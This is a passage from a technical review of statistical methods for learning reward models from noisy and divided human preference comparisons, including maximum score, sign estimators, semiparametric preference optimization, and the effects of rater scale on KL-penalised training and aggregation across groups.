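The improvement in Horter and colleagues' experiment therefore depends on the judge's information about the right answer. On their smaller dataset, accuracy was 54.6% when the scale depended on the chosen answer. It was 9.4% when they gave both answers to a question the same bias score, so that the scale depended only on the question, and 9.9% with a fixed scale.

The judge's accuracy also predicts where the method works. The share of correct answers rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 types of bias on which the judge was right more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four on which it was right less than 55% of the time. The researchers used 20 labelled examples of each type of bias to find the types on which the judge was systematically wrong, and reversed its scores for those. They also chose $k$ and $\theta$ to separate correct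 from biased answers in a validation set.

After this correction, the judge identified the more biased answer in 82.2% of validation pairs. The trained model had about the same accuracy, 82.7%, when the simulated labels were evenly split and so contained no information about which answer was right. With three biased labels for each correct one, its accuracy fell to 67.6%. The simulated human labels apparently only made the result worse, and it would be simpler to ignore them and train on the judge's verdicts. Horter and colleagues do not compare their method with this simpler one.

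Real raters would contribute some knowledge, so labels from people might be more useful than these. But real preferences also include matters of taste, which have no right answer for the judge to recognize. A judge that favors long answers could treat someone who prefers short ones as biased, and that person's choices would then get almost no weight. Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism and defend the method on the grounds that it is limited to situations where psychologists have shown that people reason badly.

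### Adjusting for how reliable feedback should be

*Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* (Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan, 2024) also adjusts the Bradley–Terry model according to how well a rater's feedback is expected to match the rater's true preferences. In tests where raters were likely to give unreliable feedback, the resulting preference models gave more weight to qualities such as factual accuracy than existing methods did. According to Horter and colleagues, adjustments of this kind use signs of difficulty, such as the time a rater spends or a model's prediction, and depend on the situation rather than on which response won.

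A scale of this type gives proper choice probabilities because it is the same whichever response the rater picks. It can also increase the inferred value of correctness. In the earlier example, raters picked the correct answer 73% of the time. If the modeller knows that their scale on such questions is 0.5, the inferred value of correctness rises from 1 to 2. But the adjustment helps only when most raters are right. If most picked the wrong answer, a lower scale would increase that answer's inferred advantage.

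When most raters are wrong for the same reason, it may be better to model the reason. *Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* proposes interpreting feedback in light of what evaluators believe an AI system did, and analyses when their values remain ambiguous even then. Suppose raters prefer a response with an invented citation because they think the source is real. A model of their beliefs could treat their choices as consistent evidence that they value real sources, whereas a low scale would treat those choices as noise.

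## Learning the order of values without modelling the noise

A careful rater and a hurried one who share the same values both pick the better response more than half the time, so the majority choice shows which response is better at any positive scale. Confounding noise with strength of preference does not affect the order either, because multiplying every gap in a context by a positive number leaves the signs of the gaps unchanged. Some methods use only this order, and others replace the logistic curve with one they learn from the data.

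### Maximum score

Write $\varepsilon$ for the difference between the random terms of the two responses, so that the rater picks the first response when $D + \varepsilon > 0$. Manski (1975), in *Maximum score estimation of the stochastic utility model of choice*, proposed an estimator that needs only one assumption about this noise, and completed the proof that it converges in *Semiparametric analysis of discrete response* (1985). The assumption is that the noise has a median of zero for every pair:

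$$\operatorname{Med}(\varepsilon \mid \text{pair}) = 0.$$

If $D$ is positive, the rater picks the worse response only when $\varepsilon$ falls below $-D$, which happens less than half the time. So

$$P(\text{first}) > \tfrac{1}{2} \quad\text{exactly when}\quad D > 0.$$

The size and shape of the noise can differ between pairs in any way that keeps the median at zero. Manski and Thompson (1985), in *Operational Characteristics of Maximum Score Estimation*, simulated a case where the noise grows faster than the gap in value between the options. The better option wins about 90% of choices at a gap of 1 but only 61% at a gap of 4. An ordinary logit fitted to data with uneven noise gave biased estimates of the trade-offs. The bias depended on how the noise varied and which gaps were common, and it was already close to its value with unlimited data.

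The median condition fails when most raters make the same mistake. It can also fail when the noise is skewed and one response is harder to judge than the other. Suppose a short answer and a long essay have the same value, raters judge the short answer without noise, and the essay's noise has a Gumbel distribution with mean zero. Raters then pick the essay only 43% of the time, because the median of a Gumbel distribution is below its mean. If the essay's noise were normal, they would pick it half the time.

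To estimate reward weights $w$, code the choice $y_i$ as 1 for the first response and −1 for the second, and let $X_i$ be the difference in features. The estimator maximises the score

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i y_i\,\operatorname{sign}(X_i \cdot w),$$

which is the share of choices that the weights predict correctly minus the share they get wrong.

In the running example, raters pick the better tone 88% of the time, the correct answer 73% of the time, and a correct, rude answer over a wrong, polite one 62% of the time. With 100 choices of each kind, weights that put correctness above tone correctly predict 88 + 73 + 62 = 223 of the 300 choices, while weights that put tone above correctness predict 199. Maximum score would find the right order even if mixed pairs made up only 1% of a large dataset, whereas a Bradley–Terry model fitted to that dataset would value tone almost twice as much as correctness.

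#### Why it recovers no magnitudes

The score is 223 whether correctness is worth 1.01 times as much as tone or 100 times as much. To learn the ratio, the modeller needs pairs in which the difference in tone varies in size. If correctness is worth two units of tone, most raters will pick a correct answer over a wrong one whose tone is 1.9 units better, but not over one whose tone is 2.1 units better. The tone difference at which the majority switches gives the ratio, however noisy the choices are.

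Manski and Thompson show that the trade-offs can be learned if at least one feature varies continuously over the whole number line and no feature is a weighted sum of the others. When every feature is discrete, a range of trade-offs may fit the data equally well. *Sharp and Robust Estimation of Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (Khan, Komarova and Nekipelov, 2023) shows that maximum score then converges to a range that includes trade-offs the data could rule out.

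Even with ideal data, the method gives the weights only up to a common multiplier. As *Maximum Score Estimation of Preference Parameters for a Binary Choice Model* (2013) points out, the method shows whether a choice probability is above or below one half, but not how much a change in a feature would alter that probability. A neural reward model leaves even more undetermined, because applying a different increasing function to each prompt's rewards does not change the order of the responses to that prompt.

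### The sign estimator

The sign estimator of Aouad and colleagues adapts maximum score to reward models, to recover the average of raters' values without giving less weight to decisive raters. It minimises

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[(2Y-1)\,\operatorname{sign}(r_1 - r_2)\big],$$

where $Y$ is 1 if the rater picks the first response and 0 otherwise. This is the 0–1 loss up to a constant and a factor of two, so minimising it also minimises the share of choices that the model predicts wrongly.

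The method assumes that raters' values are distributed symmetrically around the average. Let $\bar D$ be the average gap and $\bar D + \delta$ the gap for one rater. The share of choices that go to the first response is

$$g(\bar D) = \mathbb{E}_\delta[\sigma(\bar D + \delta)].$$

This function increases with $\bar D$. At $\bar D = 0$, each rater with a deviation of $\delta$ has a counterpart with $-\delta$, and since $\sigma(\delta) + \sigma(-\delta) = 1$, the average is one half. Raters therefore choose the first response more than half the time exactly when its average value is higher.

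In an earlier example, half the raters put weights of 2 on detail and −1 on humor, and the other half put 0 and 1. If two responses differ by $x$ in detail and $h$ in humor, the first wins a majority when

$$\sigma(2x - h) + \sigma(h) > 1,$$

which happens exactly when $x$ is positive. The sign estimator therefore gives humor a weight of zero, which is the true average, whereas the Bradley–Terry model gave it a positive weight.

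#### The cube-root rate

Aouad and colleagues prove that the angle between the estimated and true average weights shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/3}$, apart from logarithmic factors. Halving the error therefore takes eight times as many comparisons, whereas a correctly specified logit needs four times as many.

The rate follows from how little a small error in the weights changes the predictions. If the estimated weights are off by a small angle $\alpha$, the predictions change only on pairs close to a tie, which make up a share of roughly $\alpha$. Raters split almost evenly on these pairs, with probabilities within about $\alpha$ of one half, so the expected score falls by only about $\alpha^2$. Sampling noise in the difference between the scores of the true and estimated weights is about $\sqrt{\alpha/n}$. The error is therefore detectable only when $\alpha^2$ is larger than $\sqrt{\alpha/n}$,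 which means $\alpha$ must be larger than about $n^{-1/3}$.

The proof by Aouad and colleagues makes both steps precise. It requires enough pairs with nearly the same features and enough raters with values close to the average. The main term in their bound grows with the cube root of the number of features, multiplied by a constant that also depends on that number.

Econometricians had already found the cube-root rate for maximum score with a single set of weights. In *A Smoothed Maximum Score Estimator for the Binary Response Model*, Horowitz (1992) noted that the limiting distribution was too poorly understood to use for inference, and replaced the sign function with a smooth curve. According to Kallus, the smoothed version can reach a rate of $n^{-2/5}$ if the choice probabilities are smooth enough. *A Consistent Bootstrap Procedure for the Maximum Score Estimator* (2011) instead uses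 resampling for inference. *Maximum score and non-smooth M-estimators with multiway dependence* (2026) extends the theory to data clustered in several overlapping ways, such as comparisons that share raters or prompts.

#### Training and results

The 0–1 loss is flat almost everywhere, so gradient descent cannot minimise it. With a few features, a computer can search the possible weights directly, as Manski and Thompson did, but this isn't practical for a large reward model. Aouad and colleagues replace $\operatorname{sign}(t)$ with the smooth function $2\sigma(\lambda t) - 1$ and change $\lambda$ gradually during training. The logistic loss is also smooth, but minimising it amounts to fitting the Bradley–Terry model.

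The smoothed sign loss gives surprising choices much less weight than the Bradley–Terry loss does. When a choice contradicts a fitted gap of 4, its gradient is 0.98 under the Bradley–Terry loss but 0.035 under the smoothed sign loss with $\lambda = 1$. At a gap of zero, both gradients are 0.5, so the fit under the smoothed loss depends mostly on pairs with small fitted gaps.

In the simulation with 200 personas, the sign estimator reduced the angle between the estimated and true average weights from 63° to 41°. The share of pairs on which the model disagreed with the average persona fell from about 12% to 8%. With the variance between personas multiplied by 12, the sign estimator reduced the angle from 74° to 50° and disagreement from 18% to 11%. An angle of 41° is still large, but two random directions in a space of 2,880 features would be almost exactly 90° apart.

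The sign estimator also beat a method that sorts raters into groups by their choices and fits a Bradley–Terry model to each group. With two groups, that method improved on a single Bradley–Terry model, but it did worse with three or five. The personas' values did not satisfy the symmetry assumption, so the sign estimator tolerates some asymmetry. But the simulated choices all had the same scale, so the experiment does not test how well the sign estimator works with careless raters.

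#### When preferences are not symmetric

The sign estimator fails in the earlier example where 70% of people prefer one option by 1 and 30% prefer the alternative by 4. The first option is still chosen most often, so the sign estimator ranks it higher, as the Bradley–Terry model does.

Symmetry must hold for the gap between responses, not just for the value of each one. Aouad and colleagues state their general assumption for each response separately, but their proof needs the stronger condition. Take three equally common types of rater:

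| Type | Value of A | Value of B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1 | 5 | −0.9 |
| 2 | 5.1 | 6 | −0.9 |
| 3 | 6.1 | 4 | 2.1 |
| Average | 5.1 | 5 | 0.1 |

The values of A are symmetric around 5.1 and those of B around 5, but the gaps between them are skewed. A has the higher average but wins only 49% of choices, so the sign estimator ranks B first. When rewards are linear, Aouad and colleagues assume that the list of weights is symmetric as a whole, which rules out this case. Normally distributed weights satisfy that assumption, but the lognormal weights that Hess and Rose fitted to Danish travel choices do not.

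Noise that is correlated with taste also causes problems. Suppose half the raters are hurried, with a scale of 0.5, and prefer A by 1. The other half are careful, with a scale of 2, and prefer B by 0.8. The average gap favors A by 0.1, but A wins only 40% of choices. Aouad and colleagues fix everyone's scale at 1, so they recover an average of scale times value, which here gives each careful rater four times the weight of a hurried one. The sign estimator can therefore ignore differences in noise when raters share the same values, but not when careful and hurried raters have different preferences.

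### Learning the choice curve from data

Kallus's semiparametric preference optimization learns the choice curve along with the language model. The curve must rise with the reward gap but doesn't have to be logistic.

The curve must be the same for every prompt and every pair. Kallus states that the noise is independent of the prompt and both responses, and contrasts this with maximum score, which lets the curve differ between pairs. The model does not represent individual raters, but it still covers careful and hurried raters who share the same values if pairs are assigned to them at random. It doesn't cover cases where experts receive the hardest prompts or where correctness is harder to judge than tone.

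In the running example, raters agree more often about tone than about correctness, so any single increasing curve implies that tone is worth more. But they usually choose a correct, rude answer over a wrong, polite one. That implies correctness is worth more, so no single increasing curve fits both patterns.

When the noise does follow a single curve, the method can recover the relative sizes of gaps as well as their order, because the gap between A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. When careful and hurried raters compared A with B, B with C and A with C, the better response won 75%, 75% and 86% of choices. A logistic curve that gives 75% at one gap gives 90% at twice that gap, so the 86% shows how the true curve differs from a logistic one. Kallus proves that with at least three possible responses to a prompt and enough variety in the pairs, this reasoning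 determines the rewards up to a common multiplier and a constant for each prompt.

The multiplier doesn't matter here because the curve absorbs both the raters' scale and the KL coefficient, which DPO combines into one $\beta$. The developer instead sets a limit on how far the language model may diverge from its starting point, then adjusts the trained model to reach exactly that limit.

#### Three ways to train

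Profiled optimization follows Cosslett's *Distribution-Free Maximum Likelihood Estimator of the Binary Choice Model* (1983). The method sorts the pairs by their current reward gaps and fits the non-decreasing curve that makes the observed choices most probable. It then holds that curve fixed while updating the language model, and repeats both steps.

Orthogonalized optimization estimates the choice probability for a pair by averaging the choices on other pairs with similar reward gaps. Small errors in the estimated probability curve have only a second-order effect on the learned rewards. The method can return rewards with every sign reversed, so the developer has to check afterwards that options with higher rewards are chosen more often.

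Ranking optimization avoids estimating the curve by comparing pairs with other pairs. If $s_i$ is the winner's implicit reward minus the loser's in comparison $i$, the practical version minimises the sum of

$$\log\!\left(1 + e^{-(s_i + s_j)}\right)$$

over all combinations of comparisons $i$ and $j$. DPO uses only one $s_i$ at a time.

Kallus proves that, for sufficiently simple models, the error bounds for the last two methods shrink at close to $n^{-1/2}$, faster than for maximum score. Maximum score uses only whether each gap is above or below zero, whereas these methods also distinguish large gaps from small ones. The guarantees are much weaker for complex models. In one case, the bound shrinks at about $n^{-1/4}$ for the orthogonalized method and $n^{-1/12}$ for exact ranking, so halving the bound for exact ranking takes about 4,000 times as much data.

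#### Experiments with the wrong curve

Kallus tested the methods on simulated choices that followed the curve

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma\big(4(u-a)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma\big(4(u+a)\big),$$

where $u$ is the gap and $a$ controls how far the curve departs from a logistic one. With 1,000 comparisons per run, all the methods did well when $a$ was zero. As $a$ rose to 1.5, DPO got worse, and so did the ranking method, which uses a logistic loss in practice. The profiled method earned lower rewards at first but was hardly affected by the change, and the orthogonalized method did best throughout.

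A small experiment with a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had similar results for DPO. The ranking method was the most stable of the three alternatives. Kallus used a reward model to generate the choices and score the results, and ran only four replications.

The simulated raters in these tests do not behave like a mixture of careful and hurried raters. At $a = 1.5$, they pick the better response 56% of the time at a gap of 1 and 94% at a gap of 2, so their choice curve is almost flat near a gap of zero, where a mixture's curve is steepest. The tests also used the same curve for every pair, so they don't show what happens when noise depends on the prompt.

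### Order consistency and classifiers

Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, argue that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly, which they call order consistency. A correct ranking is enough to choose the best of several answers, but not for uses that depend on the size of the difference in reward. They assume that raters' accuracy depends only on the true difference in reward between two responses and rises with it, which rules out noise that varies separately with the prompt or the rater.

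One alternative to the Bradley–Terry model splits each comparison into two training examples, with the winner labelled 1 and the loser 0. An ordinary classifier learns to predict these labels from one response at a time, and its log-odds serve as the reward. The classifier therefore learns how often a response wins against the responses it is compared with. If strong responses are always compared with equally strong ones, they win half the time and can score below a weak response that is compared with weaker ones. Drawing the compared responses at random from the same language model reduces this problem.

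Sun and colleagues also prove a weak lower bound on how often a model that predicts the labels well will match the true order. If the model gets a share $\eta$ of labels wrong, the bound is at best $1 - 4\sqrt{\eta}$, minus a term for pairs that raters find hard. This is positive only if the model predicts more than 93.75% of labels correctly. No model can do that when raters make mistakes on a quarter of pairs, because it can then predict at most 75% of labels correctly. Manski's argument is a better justification for order consistency, because it requires only that raters are right more often than not.

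#### Experiments with noisier raters

To test the effect of noise, Sun and colleagues used existing reward models as simulated raters. They tried six values of the scale, from 0.5 to 10, which gave error rates from 38% down to 5%. For each setting they trained reward models on 40,000 comparisons, using responses from six language models to prompts from Anthropic's helpful and harmless datasets. Each trained reward model then picked the best of 500 answers to new prompts.

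The Bradley–Terry model did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. Above that, the classifiers lost less performance as errors increased. But every comparison in a run had the same scale and followed the logistic formula, so the Bradley–Terry assumption about noise was correct. The classifiers' advantage must have another cause, such as being easier to estimate from noisy data. The experiment did not test noise that varies within a dataset.

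The researchers also tried comparing responses to different prompts, which produced better reward models. The benefit was largest when responses to the same prompt were similar in quality, because responses to different prompts usually have larger reward gaps. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024), a longer version of the paper, calculates that with normally distributed rewards, simulated raters are right 67% of the time when the scale times the standard deviation of the rewards is 1, and 78% when it is 2. Because accuracy depends on this product, accuracy alone cannot show whether the raters were more careful or the responses more varied.

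Unlike ordinary datasets, comparisons across prompts could also show whether improving one answer is worth more than improving another. A simulated rater can easily compare a poem with a proof because it has a score for each, but it is less clear what a person would mean by preferring one to the other.

### Comparison with the heteroskedastic logit

| Method | How noise may vary | Main assumption | What it recovers |
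|---|---|---|---|
| Heteroskedastic logit | With measured features of raters, items and situations | The formula for the scale is right | Reward gaps and relative scales |
| Maximum score | In any way that keeps the median at zero | The better response wins most choices | Order, and trade-offs if features vary continuously |
| Sign estimator | Between pairs, or between raters if unrelated to taste | Raters' values are symmetric around the average | Order of average values, and average trade-offs |
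| Semiparametric preference optimization | Between raters assigned to pairs at random | One choice curve for all pairs | Reward gaps up to a common multiplier |
| Classification | With the size of the reward gap | Responses meet comparable opponents | Order of win rates |

The heteroskedastic logit recovers the most information about preferences, but it depends on a correct formula for the scale. In the running example, it assumed that mixed pairs were exactly as noisy as pairs that differed only in correctness. If mixed pairs were twice as noisy, raters would pick the correct, rude answer 56% of the time instead of 62%. The model would then estimate that correctness was worth 1.33 times as much as tone instead of twice as much, and it would still fit the data perfectly. Maximum score would still rank correctness above tone, as it should, but would not estimate the ratio.

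The methods also need different data. Maximum score and the sign estimator learn trade-offs from pairs close to a tie, where the majority switches from one response to the other. The heteroskedastic logit also needs some pairs with large gaps in value and records of whatever makes choices noisy. Maximum score can use anonymous comparisons. *Semiparametric Estimation of the Random Utility Model with Rank-Ordered Choice Data* (Yan and Yoo, 2019) gives a generalized maximum score estimator for raters who rank several responses instead of choosing between two, and it also allows noise to differ between people in any way.

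With enough data, a modeller can fit both kinds of model to the same features and compare the trade-offs they estimate. If raters share the same values and the formula for the scale is right, the estimates should agree apart from sampling error. A clear difference would suggest that the formula is wrong, that raters' values differ, or that the better response does not always win a majority.

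## What each choice implies for the values inferred

Some uses of a reward model require only the order of responses, but others depend on the size of the differences in reward between them. Changing the noise assumption can therefore leave the top-ranked response the same but alter how far training shifts a language model, or which of two groups' preferences prevails.

### Picking the best of several answers

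In best-of-n selection, a developer samples n answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward. If the assumed scale for a prompt falls from 1 to 0.5, the rewards for its answers double to fit the same choices, but the same answer still has the highest reward.

The sizes of the rewards matter once the developer compares prompts. If a system flags a prompt for human review whenever the rewards of its two best answers are less than 1.5 apart, it would flag a prompt with a gap of 1, but not the same prompt with its rewards doubled.

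Even the inferred order is reliable only if the model can adjust each prompt's rewards separately, and real reward models share parameters across prompts. The raters who pick the better tone 88% of the time in chat pick the correct answer to technical questions 73% of the time, and they pick a correct, rude answer over a wrong, polite one 62% of the time. Suppose the model has a single weight for tone, a fixed scale of 1 and far more chat pairs than technical ones. The chat pairs hold the tone weight at about 2. With equal numbers of the two kinds of technical pair, the best-fitting weight for correctness is 1.92, which is below the tone weight, so best-of-n selection would pick the polite, wrong answer. If technical questions had their own scale, the correctness weight would be 4 and selection would pick the correct answer.

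### Training with a KL penalty

The output of a language model trained with a KL penalty depends on the size of the reward gap $D$. If the starting model gives two responses equally often and the KL coefficient $\lambda$ is 0.5, the odds of the better response after training are $e^{D/\lambda}$. Every row of the table fits raters who pick that response 73% of the time.

| Assumed scale | Inferred gap | Odds after training | Share of answers |
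|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| 1 | 1 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 54.6 to 1 | 98% |

The noisier the developer assumes the raters to be, the more lopsided the trained model becomes. Since the log-odds of a choice equal $sD$, the general relationship is

$$\text{odds after training} = (\text{odds of the raters' choice})^{1/(\lambda s)}.$$

The trained model reproduces the raters' proportions only when $\lambda s = 1$, as in the first row. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that when the penalty is weak, a small gap can shift a lot of probability, so training can magnify errors that looked minor in the reward model.

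If all prompts share one scale, the developer can undo a change in it by retuning $\lambda$, but this doesn't work when the scale differs between prompts. Suppose there are two prompts like the one above, and the developer fixes the total divergence allowed from the starting model. With a scale of 1 for both, training raises the better response to 88% on each. Now suppose the developer decides, from the same rater choices, that raters were twice as noisy on the second prompt. The inferred reward gap on that prompt doubles, and keeping the same total divergence requires a $\lambda$ of about 0.73. The better response then gets 80% on the first prompt and 94% on the second.

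On questions of opinion, raters may split 73 to 27 because their tastes differ. If the modeller attributes that split to a low scale, full training pushes the language model further towards the majority than if the modeller had ignored noise.

#### Speed and normalisation

Training often stops before it reaches the best solution, and the size of the rewards also affects how fast it progresses. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies the variance of the reward across the responses a language model is likely to give. It proves that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the average variance raised to the power $-1/3$. Halving every gap between rewards cuts the variance to a quarter, which raises the minimum time by about 59% if nothing else changes. A reward model can therefore rank every pair correctly and still train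 a language model very slowly. In the paper's experiments, with models of up to eight billion parameters, training on a substitute reward with a higher variance sometimes produced better results than training on the true reward.

Razin and colleagues normalise rewards so that reward models with different units can be compared. Dividing all rewards by one number preserves the relative differences in reward scale between prompts, but some training algorithms remove those too. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several responses to a prompt, subtracts their mean reward and divides by their standard deviation. Rewards of 0, 1 and 2 become −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and so do rewards of 0, 2 and 4. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, point out that with groups of two, only the sign of the difference between the two rewards remains. If a developer estimates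 a temperature for each prompt and then trains with this version of GRPO, the estimates affect training only through any change they make to the order of responses. The size of the temperature does affect training if the algorithm subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation.

### A separate scale for every pair

If the scale can differ freely between pairs, the choices determine only the order of the responses. Suppose raters pick A over B 73% of the time, B over C 73% of the time and A over C 82% of the time. Rewards of 2, 1 and 0 fit these figures with scales of 1, 1 and 0.75. Rewards of 101, 1 and 0 also fit them, with scales of 0.01, 1 and about 0.015. Best-of-n selection gives the same result in both cases. But with a KL coefficient of 0.5, the trained model would give A 7.4 times as often as B in the first case, and would almost never give B in the second.

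A developer who wants to train on a ranking of responses has to get the sizes of the reward differences from somewhere else. *InfAlign* (2024) uses a calibrated reward, which spreads the starting model's responses evenly between 0 and 1. A response that beats 90% of the starting model's answers is then 0.4 above one that beats half of them, whether people find it slightly better or far better. Any increasing transformation of the original reward gives the same calibrated values, so errors in a prompt's scale cannot affect them, but they also contain no information about how strongly people prefer one response to another.

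Some patterns of choice don't give a consistent ranking of the options. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example in which two thirds of choices favor A over B, two thirds favor B over C, and two thirds favor C over A. No set of rewards fits these choices, whatever the positive scales. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry model gives all three options the same reward and predicts an even split for each pair.

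A reliable cycle, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, shows that noise around shared values cannot fully explain the choices. If raters share the same values and pick the better response more than half the time, a cycle can appear only by chance in a small sample. Three equally common groups can produce one reliably if they rank the responses ABC, BCA and CAB.

### When two groups disagree

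Suppose half the raters choose response A over response B with log-odds of +0.5, or 62% of the time, and the other half do so with log-odds of −2, or 12% of the time. A developer wants to know which response people value more on average.

If everyone is equally noisy, the log-odds measure strength of preference. Their average is $(0.5 - 2)/2 = -0.75$, so A loses. If instead both groups care equally, their gaps are +1 and −1, and their scales are 0.5 and 2 respectively. The average gap is then zero and the responses tie. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model fitted to the pooled choices gives a gap of −0.53, because raters as a whole pick A 37% of the time.

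| Method | Gap, first group | Gap, second group | Overall gap | Odds of B after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal noise | 0.5 | −2 | −0.75 | 4.5 to 1 |
| Equally strong preferences | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 to 1 |
| Pooled Bradley–Terry | none | none | −0.53 | 2.9 to 1 |

The last column assumes a KL coefficient of 0.5 and a starting model that gives both responses equally often. Because choices determine only the product of scale and gap, the data cannot rule out either of the first two rows, or many others. If the groups have scales $s_1$ and $s_2$, the average gap is

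$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{0.5}{s_1} - \frac{2}{s_2}\right),$$

so A wins if the second group is more than four times as consistent as the first.

Assuming equal noise gives more influence to people who choose consistently for any reason, including having more time, knowing the subject or reading in their first language. If people choose less consistently because they are working in a second language, their difficulty with the text shows up in the model as a lack of interest in the outcome.

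Assuming that everyone's preferences are equally strong prevents this, but it gives someone who barely cares the same influence as someone with a lot at stake. Suppose A is a recipe with a slightly nicer layout and B is the same recipe with an allergy warning. People with allergies probably do care more about this choice than people without them, and a model that assumes both groups care equally would discard that difference.

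Nor does collecting the comparisons anonymously avoid the choice. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that everyone has the same scale $\beta$ (which they call a temperature) and that each person's values lie between 0 and 1. They then ask how far the average value of a trained model's responses can fall below the best possible average. If each person makes one comparison, then for any method there are populations where the best average is at least

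$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

times the average that the method achieves. At a scale of 1 this is 1.08, but at a scale of 5 it is 2.5. Consistent choices make the problem worse because someone who cares a little then chooses in nearly the same way as someone who cares a lot. For large $\beta$, the worst case for standard RLHF is at least about twice this bound even without a KL constraint, and with one it can grow exponentially in $\beta$. Gölz and colleagues find that Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a mix of responses that no alternative beats on average, comes close to the bound. These are worst cases, and the choice of 0 and 1 as everyone's limits is itself an assumption about how to compare people.

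#### Compromises

With more than two responses, noise can also determine whether a compromise wins. Halpern, Micha and colleagues explain in their survey that a Bradley–Terry model with unrestricted rewards ranks responses by their average share of wins, which social choice theorists call the Borda rule. Shirali and colleagues give an example with three equally common types of reader and three lengths of summary.

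| Summary | Type A | Type B | Type C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average value, yet if everyone has a scale of 1, it beats each of the others in 50.3% of comparisons, so the reward model ranks it first. With the readers' values unchanged, it wins 59% of comparisons at a scale of 2, but only 48% at a scale of 0.5, where it ranks last. When readers choose consistently, the two mild preferences for the medium summary outweigh the one strong preference against it, whereas when their choices are noisier, the strong preference shows up more clearly in the totals.

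Many developers replace the votes on each pair with a majority label before fitting the model. According to the survey, this changes the rule to the Copeland rule, which counts how many majority contests a response wins. In the two-group example, the label is B, and nothing in the training data shows that half the raters leaned towards A.

### What an even split can mean

Suppose four raters compare two responses and split evenly. They may have made mistakes, they may hardly care which response is chosen, or they may hold firm and opposite views. In each case, a Bradley–Terry model predicts a 50% chance of either response being chosen and gives both the same reward, but equal rewards are justified only if the raters hardly care.

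| Cause of the split | Underlying reward gap | Suitable treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Error | Unknown, possibly large | Learn from better evidence |
| Near indifference | Close to zero | Give both responses the same reward |
| Real disagreement | Large, with opposite signs | Represent both views, or ask the user |

If raters can't detect a subtle mistake in a medical answer, their errors may produce an even split even though they all want correct advice. At any positive scale, a true split of 50% implies a reward gap of zero. The model can only allow for a nonzero gap if the scale is close to zero, where the choices contain almost no information about the gap. The reward then has to be inferred from similar pairs, from experts, or from raters with a reference answer.

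People may be nearly indifferent between two good answers that differ only in wording. Equal rewards are right in this case, and the trained model should produce the two answers in the same proportion as the starting model did. Collecting more labels would waste money.

Forced choices can make acceptable answers look unacceptable. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people in Malaysia to judge whether responses were acceptable, without picking a winner. Three people judged three responses to each of 107 prompts. On 79% of the prompts, more than one response was acceptable to at least two of the three people. The paper gives the example of the date of independence, which could be 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

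Chua and colleagues found that about 80% of prompts had more than one response with majority support, and they interpret this as evidence of several valid cultural perspectives. But participants accepted 65% of all responses, and accepting responses at random at that rate would have produced almost exactly the same figure. The study does show that choosing a single winner hides acceptable alternatives. Only the participants' written reasons could provide evidence that these alternatives reflect different perspectives.

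When users really disagree, for example when half want a blunt answer and half want a gentle one, equal rewards predict the votes correctly but give the language model no incentive to find out which kind of user it is talking to. Zhang and colleagues attributed most of the disagreements they examined to differences in preference like this. Experts can differ too. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (2026) traces disagreement over the safety of mental-health responses to differences between professional frameworks. It would be a mistake to treat those experts as noisy raters, since each may apply a framework consistently.

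Raters who share the same values can also read the instructions differently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one person may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Both would pass a consistency test. The remedy is to rewrite the instructions, whereas personalising the model would preserve the misunderstanding. For other cases, Ghafouri and colleagues propose that developers exclude or give less weight to answers from people with no real opinion, interpret opinions formed on the spot with caution, and train on genuine preferences using methods that can represent several views.

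Methods also differ in what they count as error. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) removes labels that contradict the recorded preference and models the remaining variation as disagreement. In its example, two annotators both call the preferred response good, but one calls the rejected response normal and the other calls it bad. They agree on which response is better but disagree about how much better it is.

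#### Adding a variance to each reward

Giving each response a variance as well as a mean can keep equal averages from hiding disagreement. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) points out that when each response has a single score, disagreement shrinks the gap between scores, but that comparisons alone don't identify a model with variances. It therefore adds two yes-or-no labels for each response, one for whether its value exceeds a lower threshold and one for whether it exceeds a higher one.

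Suppose values are normally distributed and the thresholds are 0 and 1. If 84% of a response's labels are above 0 and 50% are above 1, its mean is 1 and its standard deviation is 1. If only 69% of another response's labels are above 0 and 50% are above 1, its mean is also 1 but its standard deviation is 2, so people disagree about it more or find it harder to judge. The thresholds fix the unit, but the variance still combines error with disagreement. The method outperformed its baselines on four datasets with diverging preferences, which shows that the extra labels help but doesn't show how much of the variance comes from error and how much from disagreement.

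### Keeping disagreement visible

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single reward model with an ensemble, a small weighted set of reward models. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the reward models that score the first higher equals the share of people who prefer it. If 70% of people want detailed answers and 30% want short ones, two reward models with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 are enough for calibration.

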